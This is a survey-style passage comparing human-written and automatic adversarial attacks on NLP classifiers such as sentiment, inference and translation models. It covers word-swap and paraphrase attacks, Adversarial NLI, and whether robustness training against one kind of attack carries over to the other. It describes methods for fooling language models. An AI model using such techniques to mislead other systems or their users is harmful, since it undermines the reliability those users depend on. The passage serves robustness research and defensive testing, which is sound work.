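Two attackers can fool a system equally often and still expose different faults. A developer repairing the system needs to know which faults only people found, which only programs found, and whether fixing one group also fixes the other.

### What a search can reach

For a text x with label y, let R(x) be the set of texts that an attack can produce from x. For TextFooler, R(x) holds every version that replaces some words with nearby ones and passes the filters. For HotFlip, it holds versions with a few characters changed. If f(x′) is the model's answer to an altered text x′, the attack looks for an x′ in R(x) with

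f(x′) ≠ y

This test uses the original label because the program can't tell whether x′ deserves a new one. With two possible labels, there are four outcomes:

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer stays the same** | Model is right; search tries again | Oversensitivity; search reports a success |
| **Correct answer changes** | Insensitivity; search tries again | Model is right; search reports a success |

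The search goes wrong in the bottom row. If a swap turns "the acting is good" into "the acting is bad" and the model still answers "positive", the model has made a serious mistake, but the search records a failed attempt.

An automatic attack can miss a failure for three reasons. The allowed edits may be unable to produce the text. The attack may be able to produce the text but not count it as a failure, because the edit changes the correct answer while the model's answer stays the same. Or the search may stop before finding it. More computing power helps only with the third. Detecting the second kind requires a different test, f(x′) ≠ y′, which checks whether the model's answer to the edited text differs from the new correct label y′, and somebody has to supply that label.

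People can write almost any text, so when they miss a failure, it is usually because they didn't think of the text that would cause it. The exception is when a study's rules restrict their edits.

Jia and Liang found a partial solution to the label problem. They observed that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they left the question and the original paragraph unchanged and put the altered facts in an extra sentence at the end. As long as that sentence doesn't contradict the correct answer, the old label still holds and the ordinary test works. But the method works only for tasks that include a passage the attack can add a sentence to.

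### Edits that should have changed the answer

The clearest failure that humans found in the 2017 contest is an insensitivity error. A critic had described a film as a bizarre and sometimes repulsive exercise that was "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace". The Ohio State team changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough" and relabelled the sentence as positive. All six classifiers labelled both versions negative.

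Ettinger and colleagues list the systems' answers for two other human edits that reversed the label:

| Original wording | Edited wording | Correct answer | Systems that gave both versions the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a little too willing" | "just willing enough" | Negative → positive | 6 of 6 |
| "unnerving" (of an actor's humorless intensity) | "hilarious" | Negative → positive | 4 of 6 |
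| "fresh new work" | "dull new work" | Positive → negative | 4 of 6 |

A program that swaps one word for another could produce the last two edits if its filters allowed opposites, but it wouldn't count the results as successes. It couldn't produce the first edit, which turns four words into three and moves "willing".

Ettinger and colleagues conclude that none of the systems could infer the positive effect of "just ... enough" in a negative context. That is plausible, but one pair isn't enough to establish it. The edited sentence still contains "bizarre", "repulsive" and "weird", so a system might have detected the positive effect of the new phrase but given those words more weight. The label is also debatable, since a reader could easily take the edited sentence as a complaint. The organisers picked these pairs because they were interesting, so the table can't show how common such errors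 were.

The automatic attack from Melbourne looked for opposites that its practice classifier failed to recognise, and people then checked the labels. According to Li and colleagues, mixing words of opposite sentiment worked against most systems, as in "if you love to waste your time". They also suggest exploiting the idiom "on the rocks", because classifiers may have learned that "rock" is praise. These ideas are more like the human teams' than like TextFooler's swaps, which suggests that a program with human labellers can find some of the same faults as the human teams.

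Changing "is" to "was" produced opposite errors in two studies. Li and colleagues report that convolutional networks tended to miss the resulting change of tone. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the same edit made a different classifier change its answer when the sentiment had stayed the same. Whether the edit affects the sentiment depends on the rest of the sentence, which a search-and-replace rule ignores.

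Programs can search for insensitivity automatically if their designers know in advance how each edit changes the answer. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (2018) describes a generator for natural language inference that puts a true statement into the passive and swaps the subject and object. "A woman is using a large umbrella" becomes "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", which is definitely incorrect. Three models with 85% to 90% accuracy on ordinary statements got 1% to 5% of these reversals right.

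After training on such examples, two of the models reached 98% and 99%. The third, which ignores word order by design, reached 50%. A model that never saw the passage could spot 96% of the reversals from their absurdity alone, which makes the high scores less impressive. The study therefore also swapped people's names, as in "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name". A model without the passage got only 16% of these right. The three models that saw the passage scored 0% to 4% before retraining and 14% to 75% after, on a test of just 69 examples.

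This approach requires a separate program for each kind of edit, plus a parser and several filters. For example, the generator had to skip verbs such as "meet" and "kiss" because if Ann met Bob then Bob also met Ann, a judgement people make without noticing.

### Rewordings that only one side found

In the 2018 study, the crowdworkers and the translation-based algorithm both searched for oversensitivity by rewording the same texts with the aim of preserving their meaning. They succeeded about equally often, but the crowdworkers made much larger edits. Their rewordings differed from the originals by an average of 18.1 characters for image questions and 43.3 for film reviews, compared with 6.2 and 9.0 for the algorithm's.

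| Original | Successful rewording | Found only by |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the men? | Where are the males? | Algorithm |
| What kind of meat is on the boy's plate? | The same question with "sort" in place of "kind" | Algorithm |
| They are so easy to love... | They're so easy to love... | Algorithm |
| How many suitcases? | How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf? | Crowdworker |
| Where is the blue van? | What is the blue van's location? | Crowdworker |
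| Also great directing and photography. | Photography and directing were on point. | Crowdworker |

The algorithm couldn't have produced the suitcase question, because a translation program has no access to the photograph and so no information about the shelf. It probably couldn't have produced the questions about the van and the photography in practice either, because translation rarely rearranges a sentence. Crowdworkers, however, could have typed "males" or "they're". The gaps in Ribeiro and colleagues' table therefore reflect both limits on what the program could write and ideas that didn't occur to people.

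In about a third of the comparisons, exactly one side succeeded: 101 of 300 for image questions and 92 of 300 for film reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sides don't generate the same examples. The wording clearly differs, but the counts don't show that each side had its own set of vulnerable texts. Both sides succeeded in 54 comparisons for image questions and 31 for film reviews, compared with about 36 and 20 if the two sides' successes had been unrelated, so some texts were apparently easy to break by either method. Two crowdworkers attacking the same text would also sometimes get different results, and the study doesn't report how often.

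The search-and-replace rules give stronger evidence that people overlook failures. The totals for the experts' rules, the machine-made rules and both together imply that the experts' rules also broke only about a tenth of the image answers that the machine-made rules broke, and about a sixth of the film-review answers. The machine-made rules missed roughly half of the answers that the experts' rules broke.

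The program found failures caused by contractions ("Where's the jet?"), the British spelling "colour" and, for the model that answered questions about paragraphs, a doubled question mark. Each edit changes one or two characters. Someone asked to reword a question naturally looks for other words and has no reason to try adding a "u" or an extra question mark. A program tests such edits because it tests everything its paraphraser produces. But nobody in the study tried to fool the paragraph model by hand, so the study can't show that people would have missed the doubled question mark. Ribeiro and colleagues also report the experts' totals but not their rules, so an expert may have tried "colour".

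### Different swaps under the same rules

People and programs in the 2021 film-review study could only swap words, so they had similar freedom. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) compared the words each attacker had chosen in that data, using only the altered reviews that kept their original sentiment.

The second column below shows how many times more common the original word was than its substitute, calculated from the average difference in log frequency. The distance is between word vectors and is 0 when they point in the same direction.

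| Attacker | Original word more common by a factor of | Distance between the two words | Substitutes with a sentiment value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.8 | 0.47 | 20.7% |
| Genetic attack | 4.5 | 0.44 | 14.3% |
| BAE | 7.4 | 0.69 | 4.3% |
| SememePSO | 11 | 0.66 | 20.8% |
| TextFooler | 12 | 0.57 | 14.2% |

The clearest result is the difference in word frequency. Programs found failures by substituting much rarer words, such as "galling" for "annoying", while people mostly used words about as common as the originals. A classifier that had learned more rare words might therefore resist TextFooler and still fail on many of the human edits.

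The other differences are less clear-cut. People's substitutes were closer in meaning to the original words than those of every program except the genetic attack. The genetic attack had an advantage on this measure because it picks substitutes using the same kind of word vectors as the measure, but TextFooler does too, and it scored worse. People's successful swaps were further from the originals (0.52) than their unsuccessful ones (0.44), so they seem to have given up some accuracy of meaning to fool the classifier.

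Mozes and colleagues say that people target words with a sentiment value more than algorithms do, but the gap is small. Such words made up 22.9% of the words people replaced and 16.5% to 21.8% of those the algorithms replaced, and only the difference from BAE was statistically significant. The gap is larger among the substitutes, except for SememePSO's, which have a sentiment value as often as people's do. Some of that larger gap may come from the sentiment dictionary, which probably covers common words better than rare ones.

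People did not pick the words that the interface marked as important any earlier than other words, though swapping more important words was associated with a higher chance of success. Their edits changed the classifier's confidence most in the first few rounds and much less after the sixth. If that pattern holds elsewhere, many more tries wouldn't help people much. These results come from one small set of film reviews and may not apply to other kinds of text.

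### Statements written from scratch

The writers for *Adversarial NLI* composed new statements that no word-swapping attack could have produced. One passage described *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that remade a 1978 film of the same name. The writer stated that *Toolbox Murders* was both 41 years old and 15 years old. This was true in 2019, but the model labelled it "definitely incorrect". The correct answer required knowing the year, doing two subtractions and recognising that one title referred to two films.

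*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) sorts human-written breaks by the reasoning they require. A linguist spent several hundred hours labelling all 3,200 statements in the development sets, which contain only confirmed breaks. The linguist could give a statement several labels, but only for kinds of reasoning that helped to decide the correct answer.

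| Reasoning needed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside facts or plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic logic, such as negation, comparison or cause and effect | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| What a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Wordplay, implied meaning or rearranged grammar | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |

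The last category includes a statement that someone's initials, MALO, could be rearranged to spell "loam". It also covers what a sentence implies. One passage says that a man was one of the first to warn the Allies about the Holocaust, which implies that he wasn't the only one, but a model chose "neither" for the claim that he was.

These are shares of the successful breaks, so they don't give the model's error rate on each kind of reasoning. If writers like writing about dates, dates will be common among the breaks even if the model handles them fairly well.

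The share of numerical examples fell most in the third round, when the passages expanded from Wikipedia to news, fiction, speech and instructions. The new sources probably contain fewer birth dates and release years, which may explain much of the decline. Williams and colleagues attribute it to retraining instead. In their account, writers discovered that the first model was weak on numbers, later models learned from those examples, and writers had to look for other weaknesses. The timing doesn't fit this very well, because the share fell by only about two percentage points in the second round, even though the second model had already been trained on the first round's examples.

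Nie and colleagues had earlier analyzed 500 examples per round and also found fewer numerical examples in the third round, although they give the share as 10% in one place and 17% in another. They found that tricky language became more common in that round, while the larger analysis found it slightly less common. Any trend is therefore less certain than the broad conclusion that most of these breaks required knowledge or inference that no list of synonyms contains.

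A program can find some of these failures with a suitable template, as Kim and Allan showed with fact-checking claims about the areas of places, but a person had to think of the template first.

### Does fixing one side's failures fix the other's?

If human-written breaks and automatic attacks exploited the same underlying weakness, training a model on one should protect it from the other. Several studies provide relevant evidence, but none was designed to compare the two fairly.

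Ribeiro and colleagues retrained two models on texts altered by the machine-made rules that at least 20 of their 26 experts had accepted. The share of correct answers that those rules could overturn fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for image questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for film reviews, with little change in ordinary accuracy, so the faults were easy to fix once found. But the test used the same rules as the training, and the team didn't check whether the crowdworkers' rewordings still changed the models' answers, so a model retrained to handle "colour" may still fail on "What is the blue van's location?"

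Research on machine translation provides a more direct test, using spelling mistakes. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained models on text with artificial errors and tested them on errors people had made, taken from Wikipedia corrections and learners' essays. Nobody made those errors to fool a model, so they aren't breaks, but they show whether a defence against machine-made edits covers what people write. The scores below are BLEU scores for German-to-English translation, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

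| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 33.3 | 1.2 | 13.9 |
| Scrambled words | 33.7 | 3.0 | 33.6 | 14.5 |
| Human errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 34.6 |
| All three | 31.3 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Training on artificial typos almost eliminated the failures those typos caused, but training on either kind of error did not help with the other. The 34.6 score probably overstates how much training on human errors helps, because the training and test errors came from the same list and the model could learn particular misspellings.

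Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German errors to see why the training hadn't carried over. About a third were phonetic misspellings, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and another third left out a letter. The artificial noise moved or replaced letters but never removed one, so it couldn't produce many of the human errors.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) tried the remedy suggested by that diagnosis, adding random deletions and insertions to the training noise. With human errors inserted wherever possible, the German score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss caused by the errors. The method recovered about 28% of the loss for French and 21% for Czech. Deletions mattered most, since without them the German score fell back to 15.0.

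The same training made no real difference on Reddit posts. Those posts are also hard because of new words, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", and misspellings are only a small part of the difficulty. Protection therefore carried over from machine-made edits to human writing, but only to the extent that the edits resembled what people did.

*Adversarial NLI* allows a test in the other direction, of whether training on human-written breaks helps a model handle rule-made ones. Nie and colleagues took one version of RoBERTa trained on ordinary inference data and another also trained on the human-written examples, and compared them on an existing set of "stress tests". Adding the human-written examples raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, which fits the fact that many of those examples involved numbers. Accuracy on opposites rose by four to five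 percentage points. Scores for negation, word overlap and misspellings barely changed in this comparison, although Nie and colleagues list negation and word overlap among the tests that benefited most.

Even among human-written breaks, protection against one group didn't carry over well to the next. BERT is the best model for checking this because writers targeted a different model after the first round.

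| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Ordinary data and round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary data and rounds 1–2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary data and all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

Guessing would score about 33%. This model scored zero on the first test because that test contains only examples it had already misclassified. After training on two rounds of human breaks, BERT still scored about the same as guessing on the third. Its later improvement may not reflect better reasoning. A RoBERTa model given only the statements, without their passages, scored 42.8% on the third round after training on similar data, so much of the gain could come from habits in how people phrase true and false statements.

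*Adversarial GLUE*, the filtered test set from 2021, includes both automatic and human-made examples. Wang and colleagues used it to test RoBERTa with and without SMART and FreeLB, two training methods meant to make a model less sensitive to small input changes.

| Part of the test | Examples | RoBERTa | With SMART | With FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 431 | 56.5% | 62.9% | 52.0% |
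| BERT-Attack | 324 | 60.5% | 65.1% | 52.9% |
| SememePSO | 496 | 49.8% | 62.7% | 51.2% |
| Rearranged sentences | 672 | 50.5% | 55.3% | 50.8% |
| Experts' templates on negation and time | 303 | 37.8% | 39.3% | 66.9% |
| Rules on numerical reasoning | 194 | 28.4% | 28.4% | 23.7% |
| *Adversarial NLI* | 193 | 16.6% | 15.5% | 29.0% |

SMART helped with every kind of automatic edit in the table and made almost no difference to the human-made parts. FreeLB did roughly the reverse, though it lowered the score on numerical rules. A developer would have chosen SMART over FreeLB after testing only with TextFooler, and FreeLB over SMART after testing only with *Adversarial NLI*.

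Wang and colleagues call the last three parts human-crafted, but only *Adversarial NLI* consists of sentences that people wrote freely. FreeLB's 29.0% on that part is still below chance. The people who wrote the sentences had targeted RoBERTa in two of the three rounds, so the higher score may only mean that FreeLB made the model less like the one they were trying to fool. The result for SMART is more convincing because it shows gains on four kinds of automatic attack but none on three kinds of human-made test.

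Fixing one kind of error can also make the other worse. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) studies a trade-off between "fickle" models, which are oversensitive, and "obstinate" ones, which are insensitive. A model that has learned to ignore synonym swaps may also ignore a swap that reverses the meaning. The paper proposes training on both kinds of example at once. Most automatic attacks test only for oversensitivity, so a team that relied on them could make its model more obstinate without noticing it in its test scores.

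### Language models widen the search

Language models let programs generate a much wider range of texts. Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and edited sentences. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, those pairs came from existing datasets of counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a text that often have a different correct answer. A user can ask Polyjuice for a particular kind of change, such as a negation, an insertion or a deletion, so it can write many edits that TextFooler couldn't.

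*AutoCAD* (2022) points out that people have to label Polyjuice's output, because the generator doesn't aim for a particular answer. One way to use Polyjuice without labels is to keep the sentences that change the model's prediction most. The survey describes this as a way to explain a model's behaviour, and it works for that purpose. As a search for errors, however, it misses the same insensitivity errors that the early automatic attacks missed, where the prediction should have changed and didn't.

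*AutoCAD* also argues that human rewrites lack variety and can introduce new accidental patterns into training data. A generator might help with these problems if people checked its labels.

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a system in which a large language model proposes tests and a user checks them, organises them and steers the model towards better ones. After fixing the faults, the user starts testing again. Because a person decides the right answer, the system can count insensitivity errors as well as oversensitivity. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that, across eight tasks, AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs than existing approaches did. That gain is much larger than the roughly 25% that people added in 2018 by choosing among machine paraphrases, although the two figures measure different things.

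Other recent work uses language models for the older kind of search. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, generated rewordings of inference statements and kept only those that the model under attack judged to imply the original and be implied by it. If the model then gave the two statements different answers, it had contradicted itself. This method avoids relying on an outside similarity score, but the error could be in the model's judgement of equivalence rather than in its answers. Performance fell by an average of 12.92% on data like the models' training data and 23.71% on other data.

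*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) uses a similar test and counts a model as fooled if any of several rewordings changes its answer. It treats the rewordings as logically equivalent to the original, so it tests only for oversensitivity, as TextFooler did in 2019.

A model that can change a text in more ways can still miss failures that people find. In the 2026 study of real and invented stories, people often found rewrites that made a true story look invented. Llama 3.3 rarely did, even with ten attempts and feedback, although it could write any story that a person could.
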